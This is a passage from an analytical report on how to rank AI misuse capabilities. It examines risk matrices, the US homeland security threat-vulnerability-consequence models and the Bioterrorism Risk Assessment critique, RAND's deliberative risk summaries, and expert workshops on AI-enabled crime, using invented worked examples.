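| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.141 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |

Every hazard in the medium cells has a risk below 0.125, and every low hazard has a higher risk than that, so the matrix ranks every medium-low pair in the wrong order. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, it reverses four in nine pairs and ties the rest. Following the matrix and breaking ties with a coin toss would therefore rank 28 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin for every pair.

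This happens because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and here the balanced hazards fall in the low cell. The same reversal occurs for any constant between 0.5 and 1. But if the constant is between 1 and 1.5, the balanced hazards fall in the high cell, and the matrix gets every comparison between ratings right. A negative correlation makes the reversal possible but does not guarantee it.

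### Why no colouring solves the problem

Doubling a risk's likelihood and halving its severity leaves their product unchanged, so risks of equal size lie along a curve. The cells of a risk matrix have straight edges, so no arrangement of them can follow that curve. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), on the blog Eight to Late, explains what Cox derived from this.

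Cox began with the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. Red and green cells then cannot share an edge. A red cell also cannot lie in the lowest band of either axis, since that band starts at zero and includes risks close to zero. Cox also required that a small change not move a risk straight from green to red, and that risks of equal size share a colour as far as possible at the extremes. With these requirements added, every cell in the lowest band of either axis must be green.

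A consistent matrix therefore gives its lowest rating to every misuse capability in the lowest likelihood band, however many people it could kill. Colouring the most severe cell in that band red would give top priority to some negligible risks.

Even a correct risk rating is not enough to decide spending, because it doesn't measure how much harm a safeguard would prevent. Suppose a high-rated risk causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and a safeguard would prevent 5 percent of it. A medium-rated risk causes $20 million, and a safeguard that costs the same would prevent half of it. The second safeguard would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, twice as much as the first. Vatanpour and colleagues cite a similar objection by the risk researchers Ball and Watt, who argue that the best use of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence.

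Cox also objects that users must make subjective choices when consequences are uncertain, and may reach opposite ratings for the same risk. Capability C, the very rare attack in the previous section, has a median harm of about $1.9 billion and a mean of $11 billion. On a dollar version of the UK scale, it is "significant" by the median and "catastrophic" by the mean.

### Do misuse capabilities fit Cox's example?

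Severe misuses tend to be hard because they involve more steps and better-defended targets. People also rarely list misuses that are both hard and nearly harmless. Risk management has already made many hazards with serious consequences less frequent, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out. Most entries in a risk matrix therefore run from easy and minor to hard and severe, with few that are easy and severe or hard and minor.

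Moderately difficult misuses that do moderate harm, such as extorting mid-sized companies, might then fall in the low cell. A two-by-two matrix would rank them below both petty fraud and attempts at mass killing. That ranking would be a serious mistake if the moderate misuses caused the most expected harm, as in Cox's example, but correct if they caused the least. An evaluator can't tell from the correlation alone whether the ranking is right.

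### The three invented capabilities in a matrix

Suppose the evaluator places capabilities A, B and C on a grid with the UK's likelihood bands, measured over one year, and dollar impact bands for the typical harm of one event. Half of A's frauds cost less than about $13,000 and half of B's intrusions cost less than $0.8 million, so the typical harm of each falls in the lowest impact band, which covers anything up to $10 million. Both happen every year, so A and B share the cell with likelihood 5 and impact 1. C has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4.

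AI does not move A, B or C on the matrix. It adds 50,000 successful frauds and 500 successful intrusions a year, but A and B were already in the top likelihood band. C's yearly chance rises from 1.5 to 4.4 percent, which keeps it in the 1 to 5 percent band. Over the two years that the UK uses for malicious risks, the chance would rise from 3.0 to 8.6 percent, and C would move up a band. The length of the assessment period therefore affects whether a threefold uplift changes a risk's band. Even a tiny uplift would move a risk up a band if it was just below the boundary.

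Multiplying the scores gives C 12 points and A and B 5 each. But with AI, A and B each cause $2.25 billion of expected harm a year, and C about $0.5 billion. C also comes last by the harm that AI adds, which is what the evaluator wants to rank.

The cell that B shares with A doesn't show B's tail. About one intrusion in 90,000 costs more than $1 billion, so with 1,500 successful intrusions a year, the annual chance of at least one such loss is 1.7 percent. B therefore belongs in C's cell as well as A's. Plotting B only at a reasonable worst case of $1 billion would ignore nearly all of its expected harm, because events above that size account for only about 2 percent of it.

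### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on infections spread by blood transfusion. They chose this subject because, after HIV and hepatitis C spread through transfusions, researchers had estimated how often donated blood carries various infections. The data covered 12 hazards in Canada from 1987 to 1996, with frequencies from less than one in a million to nine in ten. They judged severity using criteria from the UK's National Health Service and gave the five severity bands values from 10 to 100,000. They then multiplied each hazard's frequency by its severity and compared the result with the hazard's colour in the matrix.

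The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. The matrix compressed the range severely, giving the same low rating to hazards with risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But it did not reverse the order of the real hazards. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a risk of 90, well above every hazard rated low.

Vatanpour and colleagues had no observations in the middle of the frequency range, so they fitted a curve to their data and generated four hypothetical hazards from it to look for reversals. Two of these received a medium rating with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus received a low rating even though its observed risk was higher, at 3. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in their real data.

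The shape of their curve helps explain the result. Risk is lowest at a frequency of about 1 in 15,000 and rises towards both ends, whereas in Cox's example it peaks in the middle. A matrix that gives the middle a low rating therefore rates these infections mostly correctly.

But the test is a weak guide to misuse. It covers only 12 hazards, and its reversals depend on invented hazards. It also assigns a single value to each severity band, so it can't detect errors caused by differences within a band. For instance, HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease both receive a value of 100,000. In a list of misuse capabilities, differences within the top band could be very large.

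### The case for matrices

A matrix is easy to make and explain. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, says matrices make priorities somewhat more consistent, keep workshops on track and present complex data concisely. He concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. *Safety Risk Matrices*, from the UK Ministry of Defence, recommends them for screening, to help decide which issues to treat first and which need no further attention for now.

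An AI developer could have hundreds of misuse scenarios to consider and time for only a few experiments. Its staff could place all of them on a risk matrix in a few days. If one specialist puts a scenario in the lowest likelihood band and another puts it three bands higher, the developer has found a question worth studying. Publishing the matrix also lets outsiders dispute individual scores. The UK government has experts from industry, charities and universities challenge its risk assessments before publication.

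Vatanpour and colleagues defend matrices on similar grounds. They offer no better tool for hazards that lack data on frequency and severity, and they value the discussion that building a matrix prompts. But they insist that the results should only inform a decision.

Krisper recommends replacing matrices with simulations of the possible losses, based on an estimated range for each quantity. Lack of data is a weak reason not to do this, since an analyst who can choose a 1 to 5 percent band has already given a range. However, Krisper acknowledges that overlooking an important factor makes both methods unreliable, and an analyst can enter poor guesses into a simulation as easily as into a matrix.

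### Logarithmic bands and the open top

Users can improve a matrix by making its bands logarithmic, so that each covers values a fixed number of times larger than the last. Vatanpour and colleagues report that Levine proposed this as a remedy for range compression. The UK already uses bands for likelihood and deaths that grow about fivefold at each step.

A risk matrix limits ranking errors when the upper end of every band, on both axes, is five times the lower end. The largest risk in a cell is then at most 25 times the smallest. Users should add the two scores instead of multiplying them, because each extra point on either axis stands for a fivefold increase in risk. When two totals differ by one point, the risk with the higher total can still be the smaller one, but by no more than a factor of five. Totals that differ by two or more points always put the risks in the right order.

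Vatanpour and colleagues describe another repair, used by water suppliers in Alberta, Canada. Analysts there score frequency and consequence numerically, multiply the scores, and use the product to place each risk on the grid. This probably prevents results worse than random, but only if the scores are sound.

Neither repair works for a band with no upper limit. The UK's top band includes every event that kills more than 1,000 people. An older edition, *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (UK government), put additional deaths from an influenza pandemic at between 20,000 and 750,000. That range would cross at least two boundaries if the fivefold bands continued, but all of it falls in the top band. In 2026, a pandemic shares a cell with the failure of water infrastructure, so the matrix doesn't show which is worse. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) accordingly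 names both as the most severe risks facing the UK.

The problem is greatest in the cell that combines the top impact band with a likelihood below 0.2 percent. It includes both a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,001 deaths (about a millionth of an expected death) and a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth (about eight million expected deaths). Cox's rule for the lowest band would make this cell green, but some of the risks in it are larger than almost anything in the red cells. Many of the weapons scenarios that most worry AI developers would fall in this cell.

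The Ministry of Defence says that each axis must span the full range of outcomes considered possible. Extending the UK's death bands up to the world's population would take about ten more bands. But a heavy-tailed risk would then span many bands, so a single position would still misrepresent it. The evaluator could instead estimate a separate likelihood for each band. The table gives these estimates for A, B and C, as the yearly chance of at least one event before and after AI.

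| Harm from one event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Nearly 100% throughout | Nearly 100% throughout | 0 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.01% → 0.015% | Nearly 100% throughout | 0 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | About 0 | 29% → 40% | 0 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | About 0 | 1.1% → 1.6% | 1.4% → 4.1% |
| Over $10 billion | About 0 | 0.04% → 0.05% | 0.12% → 0.36% |

A and B no longer look alike, and C's uplift now shows, because its chance of an event above $10 billion moves from the lowest likelihood band to the next. But the last row still has no upper limit, and it accounts for about 79 percent of C's expected harm. If C's tail exponent were 1.02 instead of 1.1, the final figure in that row would rise only from 0.36 to 0.43 percent, while C's mean harm per success would more than quadruple. More rows would reveal the difference, but the evaluator would have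 to estimate the chance of events that nobody has observed. With those rows, the matrix would in effect be a table of exceedance probabilities, and it would need much the same inputs as the methods it was meant to replace.

Showing uncertainty has similar limits. The UK gives its scores a confidence rating and draws lines from each point on the individual risk charts to show the uncertainty. The uplift in the previous section could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.23 to 6.2, so its line would cross at least two likelihood boundaries. The line would show how uncertain the evaluator is, but not the mean uplift, which determines expected harm. A line in an open-ended band also has no scale, so its length can't show how wide the uncertainty is.

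An evaluator with a long list of capabilities can still use closed, logarithmic bands to set aside those that score at least two points below the rest. Any capability whose plausible harm reaches the open-ended band needs a separate estimate. A capability whose misuse succeeds many times a year also needs one, because the top likelihood band gives the same score to all higher volumes.

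## Threat, vulnerability and consequence models in homeland security

A capability that a risk matrix can't place needs a separate estimate. The US government formed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from 22 agencies after the attacks of September 2001, and DHS began to produce such estimates for terrorism in its first years. Congress urged it to assess newly recognised risks with the help of the national laboratories. Brown and Cox (2011) recount in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed to study nuclear reactor accidents.

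### The product and its uses

Analysts often estimate terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. This is the earlier formula for expected harm, with the chance of an attack in place of the number of attempts a year.

Suppose a port has a 2 percent chance of being attacked each year, half of the attacks would succeed, and a successful attack would cost $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year. A railway station has a 10 percent chance of being attacked, but only one attack in ten would succeed, and a successful attack would cost $100 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, so the port ranks first even though attackers are five times as likely to try the station. The calculation avoids the ties and open-ended bands of a matrix, but analysts must estimate a number for every term.

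*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examines several methods that use this formula to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure. It is a separate paper from Cox's critique of matrices. Its examples come from RAMCAP, a framework DHS used for critical assets. The department's most ambitious ranking of this kind dealt with biological weapons.

### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

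A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats regularly to guide spending on defences. In January 2006, DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths from terrorist use of each. The rankings remain classified, but DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's committee published its findings as *A Call for Change* (2008).

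The assessment used an event tree, which divides an attack into stages. Each stage branches into possible outcomes, each with a probability. The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities along its path. In a hypothetical tree, if attackers choose a given weapon 10 percent of the time, obtain it in 20 percent of those cases, and then escape detection half the time, the path has a probability of 1 percent. If the attack would kill 500 people, the path contributes five expected deaths. The risk from the weapon is the sum of expected deaths over all its paths.

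The DHS tree had 17 stages in six phases, from the choice of agent and target through acquisition, production, transport and attack to the response. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the council's report, explains that DHS ran a separate tree for each agent, the largest with 192,928 scenarios. Specialists estimated thousands of probabilities, each as a range. The software sampled those ranges 500 times per agent and calculated the mean, 5th percentile and 95th percentile of expected deaths.

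DHS then divided all the results by an undisclosed constant so that the 28 means added up to 1. The committee objected that this made the results useless for many decisions. If two agents account for 60 and 40 percent of the total, they might cause six and four expected deaths a year, or 6,000 and 4,000. A ranking of AI misuse capabilities that gave only shares would have the same fault, because the shares would stay the same even if a new model doubled the harm from every capability.

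The committee also found mathematical errors and needless complexity. Specialists had to give a range for each probability, although the committee showed that the mean alone would have given the same result. If a specialist thinks a step's chance of success is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the expected risk is the same as for a 20 percent chance. The specialist must give the mean rather than a best guess, which can be far lower, as the example of uncertain uplift showed. The models of how disease would spread needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all members of the committee, warn in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that such detail gives an illusion of precision.

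The committee's most basic objection was that DHS treated attackers' decisions as random events, like the failure of a pump, with probabilities that specialists estimated in advance. The committee argued that terrorists watch the defences and pick whatever serves their aims, so the analysis should calculate the probability of each choice.

Parnell and colleagues illustrate this with the attacks of September 2001. Specialists would have assigned small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is incomplete because an event tree adds up the risk from all its paths, and thousands of unlikely paths can add up to a large risk. Averaging over plans that an attacker would compare is the more serious error. If ten plans have expected death tolls of 1,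 2, 3 and so on up to 10, an attacker who picks at random causes 5.5 deaths on average, and one who picks the most harmful plan causes 10 on average.

The committee proposed three kinds of model that calculate the attacker's choice. In one, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever the investment made available. The committee unanimously advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS corrected its faults. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

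*Homeland Security R&D Roadmapping* (Brandt, 2008), a short review for Sandia National Laboratories that drew on the committee's findings, reached similar conclusions. Brandt found nothing in the method that translated a change in spending into a change in risk. But participants told him that they had learned a lot from bringing scientific and intelligence specialists together, and the work had shown which gaps in scientific knowledge mattered most to the results. An assessment can therefore help in choosing research even when its ranking is unreliable.

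Congress also requested a broader review of the department's methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) kept threat, vulnerability and consequence as the three components but recommended treating risk as a function of them, taking full account of how complex each one is in terrorism. Such a function can let the chance of an attack depend on how well the defender has protected the target, rather than simply multiplying three separate numbers.

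### When attackers switch

Suppose attackers have two routes, and a successful attack by either causes 100 units of harm. The first route succeeds 40 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. Nine in ten attackers use the first. A new safeguard then cuts the first route's chance of success to 10 percent.

| | Success, route 1 | Success, route 2 | Share using route 1 | Expected harm per attack |
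|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 39 |
| After, if nobody switches | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 12 |
| After, if everybody switches | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 |

An analyst who held the shares fixed would credit the safeguard with preventing 27 units of harm, when it might prevent only nine. If attackers always take the better route, cutting the first route's chance of success to 0.3 would have been enough to bring the harm down to 30, and any spending to cut it further was wasted.

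Switching can also change which safeguard is best. Suppose the same money could instead fund a balanced safeguard that reduces the chance of success on both routes to 0.2. Expected harm would then be 20 whichever route attackers chose. With the concentrated safeguard, expected harm would be 12 if the share of attackers on each route stayed fixed, but 30 if everybody switched to the second route. The concentrated safeguard is better only if fewer than half of attackers end up on the second route.

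Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, recommends replacing the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence with models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. Here such a model would choose the balanced safeguard.

### Restricting one AI capability while another remains

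The two routes could also represent two kinds of misuse. Suppose each succeeds 10 percent of the time without AI, one AI capability raises the first's success rate to 40 percent, and another raises the second's to 30 percent. The table gives the expected harm per attack under each restriction.

| Capabilities restricted | Shares stay at 90 and 10 percent | All attackers take the better route |
|---|---|---|
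| None | 39 | 40 |
| First only | 12 | 30 |
| Second only | 37 | 40 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With fixed shares, restricting the first capability prevents 27 units, restricting the second prevents two, and restricting both prevents 29, the sum of the two. If attackers take the better route, restricting only the first prevents 10 units and restricting only the second prevents none, but restricting both prevents 30. An evaluator who scored each capability separately would rank the second last, even though it accounts for 20 of the remaining 30 units once the first is restricted. Developers should therefore compare sets of restrictions as well as single ones, and rescore the list after each new restriction.

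Few real attackers are this flexible. A gang that commits invoice fraud may lack the skills to break into networks, and some of its members may give up if AI stops helping them. If nobody gives up and the number of attempts stays the same, the true result should lie between the two columns. An evaluator who can't estimate how many attackers would switch can at least report both figures, and if the figures are close, switching makes little difference to the result.

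### What attackers know

Brown and Cox show that a defender can make a bad decision even after correctly predicting which choice attackers prefer. In their example, a successful attack on either of two port cities would kill a million people. An attack has a 30 percent chance of success at the eastern port and a 60 percent chance at the western one. The defender can protect one port heavily, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, which reduces them to 200,000 at each.

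A standard analysis predicts an attack on the western port. Protecting that port heavily leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender divides the money between the two ports. Dividing the money is better, however, if the attackers can find out beforehand whether the western attack would work. Six times in ten they go ahead and succeed, and otherwise they turn to the eastern port, where they succeed 30 percent of the time. Protecting only the western port then leaves 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 if the money is divided.

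If the defender doesn't know what the attackers can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The worst case here is that attackers can investigate both ports and choose the eastern one whenever both attacks would work. In that case, protecting only the western port leaves 342,000 expected deaths, while dividing the money still leaves 144,000.

They also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat because they call off attempts that would fail, but their figures don't support this if threat means harm. Attackers who investigate both ports strike only 72 percent of the time but succeed whenever they do, so their overall success rate is 72 percent, compared with 60 percent for uninformed attackers, who always strike. An AI system that helped attackers judge their plans could therefore add to risk without making any plan easier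 to carry out.

Past success rates can also mislead. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical record of two types of attack, in which elite attackers mostly use one type and ordinary attackers mostly use the other.

| Successes | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

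Type 2 works about twice as well as type 1 for both groups, and type 1 has the higher overall rate only because the elite prefer it. A defender who saw only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against type 1, and if that pushed attackers towards type 2, more attacks would succeed. Records of AI misuse could mislead in the same way if skilled criminals used a model for one kind of crime and novices used it for another. To avoid this, an evaluator would need to separate the records by the attackers' skill.

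Attackers may also respond to the assessment itself. If a defender ranks five attacks by likelihood and attackers avoid the top two and the bottom two, they will choose the middle one and make the ranking wrong. If they are unsure what works and copy the defender's top entry, whichever attack the defender ranked first will become the most likely. Developers who publish ranked lists of dangerous capabilities could influence attackers in the same ways, though attackers learn little from a broad category.

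### The case for keeping the product

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), which disputed the National Research Council's criticism. According to Brown and Cox, Ezell and colleagues called expected consequences a useful "first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on the analyst's current knowledge, whether it concerns an attack, an earthquake or an engineering failure. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems.

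Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can refute a general claim. They cited research in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses.

Ezell had cited a military crisis-forecasting project that aimed for 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that a naive model could come close to this target largely by assuming that existing conditions would continue. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict. Likewise, a forecast that a new kind of AI misuse will not happen this year would look accurate until the first case occurred.

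Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence gives the correct expected harm for a single scenario if vulnerability is the chance of success for the attacks that take place and consequence is the mean harm from those that succeed. Errors arise when analysts estimate the terms separately. Suppose a building is unguarded on half of all days, and attackers strike only on those days and always succeed. An inspector who visits on random days would estimate its vulnerability at 50 percent, but the correct figure is 100 percent. If a second building has the same threat and consequence but a constant vulnerability of 60 percent, the inspector would wrongly rank it as the greater risk. Cox shows more generally that correlations between the terms can reverse a ranking.

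Ezell and colleagues' defence of the formula is reasonable for describing present risk, provided the estimates take such correlations into account. It is weaker for choosing safeguards, because a safeguard may change the attackers' behaviour and therefore every term in the product. An evaluator deciding which AI capability to restrict can still use the formula, but has to re-estimate the terms for each possible restriction.

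### RAND's risk summaries

DHS later commissioned a new comparison of dangers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had complained that earlier strategic reviews did not document their risk methods well enough for others to check them. In response, RAND, a research organisation, set out a method in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018). It selected 28 threats and hazards, from nuclear attack and cyber attack to human trafficking and volcanoes, and described each on a summary sheet with the same headings instead of reducing it to one number.

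For deaths, injuries and economic damage, the sheets give low, best and high estimates of both the annual average and the greatest harm in a single episode. Harms harder to count, such as environmental damage and loss of public confidence, are rated low, medium or high. The sheets also record how often the event happens, how predictable it is and how precise the estimates are. They can show that one danger causes steady losses while another causes rare disasters, which a single product of threat, vulnerability and consequence can't show.

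Willis and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on considerable subjective judgement in the sheets and could not fill all the gaps in the data. Outsiders can repeat the procedure but can't check the estimates, because the sheets are not public.

### Ranking by deliberation

To rank hazards from summary sheets, somebody has to decide how much a death matters compared with lost money or public confidence. RAND's sheets follow the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risk, which researchers first developed for health, safety and environmental policy. Lundberg and Willis adapted it to homeland security, and Sam Houston State University's *Study finds new tool to measure homeland security risks* (2016) summarises their trial with ten hazards and 26 members of the public.

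The workshops lasted five to six hours, according to RAND's slides, *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*. Participants first read the summaries and ranked the hazards individually. They then ranked the attributes by importance, which produced a second, calculated ranking of the hazards. After comparing the two, they could revise their own ranking. Next, each group discussed the hazards and agreed on a joint ranking. Finally, participants ranked the hazards individually again and were free to dissent from the group.

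Agreement between participants rose in all three workshops. The average correlation between their rankings went from 0.29 to 0.77 in the first, from 0.44 to 0.54 in the second and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Earlier studies of other risks found similar increases, for example from 0.59 to 0.86 among members of the public who ranked health and safety risks. In a statistical model of participants' final rankings, the group's ranking had a weight of 0.66 and the participant's own first ranking had a weight of 0.36, which suggests that participants did not simply copy the group.

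RAND also asked a nationally representative panel of 528 people to rank the same hazards after reading a short summary, and the results were very different. The figures are average ranks, where 1 is the greatest concern.

| Hazard | Workshops | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricane | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquake | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Tornado | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear detonation | 5.6 | 4.7 |
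| Explosive bombing | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spill | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attack | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyber attack | 9.2 | 5.0 |

The survey respondents worried more about terrorism and about hazards they had experienced. The workshop rankings followed the data more closely, with a correlation of 0.83 with a ranking by average deaths a year, compared with 0.35 for the survey.

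This is good evidence that the process makes people more consistent and more attentive to the summaries, but not that the resulting order is right. Participants who read the same summaries would share any errors in them, and some of the agreement may come from social pressure. The workshops were small, and the participants did not represent the wider public. Cyber attacks ranked last, but this is little evidence about AI misuse today because the companion survey dates from May 2013.

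The rankings also correlated more closely with average harm (0.83) than with the greatest number of deaths in a single event (0.58). With only ten hazards, the difference may be partly chance, but it matters for heavy-tailed misuse because a group that thinks mainly in annual averages may rank a rare catastrophe low without discussing whether it should.

### From terrorism to AI

In April 2024, DHS (2024) announced AI safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which it wrote with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidelines sort the risks to infrastructure into three broad categories and offer a four-part strategy for reducing them. DHS also announced a report by its office for countering weapons of mass destruction on how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The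 report recommends steps to reduce the threat and sets longer-term objectives.

The announcement does not rank the categories or the types of weapon. It gives no figures for the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, the harm it would cause or how much AI changes any of these. The categories and recommendations can help a power station operator check its systems, but an AI developer can't tell from them whether to restrict help with network intrusion before help with weapons.

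RAND's method could organise the missing estimates, but AI would probably not have its own sheet. Willis and colleagues left out developments that only change other hazards, such as climate change, which affects floods and hurricanes. AI also mostly changes existing kinds of attack, so an evaluator would add AI's effect to the sheet for each kind, much as the UK government asks officials to do for its risk register.

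The table shows the economic entries for the three invented capabilities, before and after AI. A heavy-tailed harm has no fixed "greatest harm in a single episode", so the table gives the event size that attackers would exceed once in 100 or 1,000 years on average.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm a year | $1.5 billion → $2.25 billion | $1.5 billion → $2.25 billion | $0.17 billion → $0.50 billion |
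| Exceeded once in 100 years | $2.2 million → $2.5 million | $1.1 billion → $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion → $3.9 billion |
| Exceeded once in 1,000 years | $4.6 million → $5.3 million | $5.0 billion → $6.5 billion | $12 billion → $32 billion |

The sheet distinguishes A from B, which tie on average harm, and shows that AI adds most to C's worst events. The evaluator must still decide how much weight to give those events relative to the yearly average. Lengthening the period from 100 to 1,000 years roughly doubles A's worst event but makes C's about eight times larger. If the sheet didn't state the period, C could look only slightly worse than B or several times worse, depending on which period was used.

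## Expert judgement of ease and harm

Participants in RAND's workshops ranked hazards using summary sheets of estimates. For many forms of AI misuse no such estimates exist, so an evaluator has to ask experts how easy and how harmful each one would be. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes the clearest attempt to do this for AI, a two-day workshop that University College London held in February 2019. The 31 delegates were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and other public bodies, and seven people from companies. They rated crimes that AI might make possible within about 15 years.

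### Sorting crimes on a grid

The delegates worked in mixed groups of four to six and judged each crime on four criteria:

- **Harm** is the damage to victims and society.
- **Profit** is how far the crime would achieve the criminal's aim, which could be money, terror or a ruined reputation.
- **Achievability** is how feasible the crime would be, given the technology and data it needs.
- **Difficulty of defeat** is how hard it would be to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable.

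Groups rated the crimes on each criterion separately, so a crime could score high for harm even if hardly anybody could commit it. They used a simple form of Q-sorting, a method that forces ratings into a rough bell curve. Each group arranged sticky notes on a 16-square grid with seven columns, which held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes. Most crimes therefore ended up near the middle, and the group could spend its time on the extremes.

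The organisers scored the columns from −3 to 3, averaged the scores across groups, and rescaled each criterion to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated a level of concern for each crime:

concern = min(a + d, h + p)

Here a is achievability, d is difficulty of defeat, h is harm and p is profit. The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents its impact. The smaller sum sets the rating, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high.

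Impersonation by fake audio or video ranked first. The other five crimes in the top group were the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Art forgery ranked last. The delegates worried most about crimes that could affect many people at once, and gave AI-assisted stalking a low harm score because it targets one person at a time.

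These results show how AI crime looked to the delegates in early 2019. They met more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and were unsure whether criminals could use machine learning to attack many computer systems at once. They rated attacks with driverless vehicles as highly achievable, although nobody could yet buy a fully driverless car. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that concerns in the news at the time, such as election interference, influenced the ratings. The ranked crimes do not include any involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

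### What the rule does to a rare catastrophe

The rule itself could still be applied to a current list of misuses. The table shows the results for three of them, using invented scores.

| | a | d | h | p | a + d | h + p | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fraud | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but catastrophic attack | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

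The catastrophic attack ranks far below the average misuse, and a higher harm score would not raise its rank. Whether h is 2, 3 or 10, the likelihood sum is still the smaller one, so the level of concern stays at −1.5. An attack that could kill a billion people would rank no higher than an equally difficult one that could kill a thousand, although its expected harm would be a million times greater.

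The rule also counts uplift unevenly. If AI raised the attack's achievability from −2 to −0.5, its level of concern would rise from −1.5 to 0. The same improvement in the achievability of fraud would not change fraud's score, because impact already limits it, so an AI system could cause a million extra frauds without affecting the ranking.

Sorting loses information even before anyone applies the rule. The top column for harm holds only one note, so the method requires the same range compression seen earlier. The most harmful misuse goes in that column whether it does twice as much damage as the next or a million times as much. Capability C, the rare attack in the earlier examples, does the most harm per success whether its mean is $11 billion or $51 billion, so its note would go in the same column either way, even though that difference moved it from last place to first.

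Caldwell and colleagues say they were unsure how to weight the four criteria. Counting profit as part of impact is debatable, since a profitable crime also attracts more attempts. If profit counted towards likelihood instead, fraud's level of concern would fall from 0.5 to −0.5, which is below average.

Crimes that are harder to defeat are rated as more concerning, but trying to prevent a crime that nobody can stop is a poor use of a safety budget. Caldwell and colleagues therefore suggest that the best targets for intervention are crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat.

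### Levels of concern in biology

Biologists have been making similar judgements for longer. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that raised particular concern, but a list gives no order of priority. In *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), another committee proposed a framework for comparing capabilities that arise from synthetic biology, the redesign of living things. It has four criteria:

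- **Usability of the technology** covers how easy and cheap it is to use and how fast it is improving.
- **Usability as a weapon** covers production, delivery, the likely number of casualties and how predictable the results would be.
- **Requirements of actors** are the expertise, resources and organisation that an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation** is how well a society could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and limit the damage.

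The first and third criteria measure ease, the second mixes ease with severity, and the fourth resembles Caldwell's difficulty of defeat. The committee combined them through discussion, without a formula. It was more concerned about work with known agents than about the design of entirely new ones, which required knowledge that nobody yet had.

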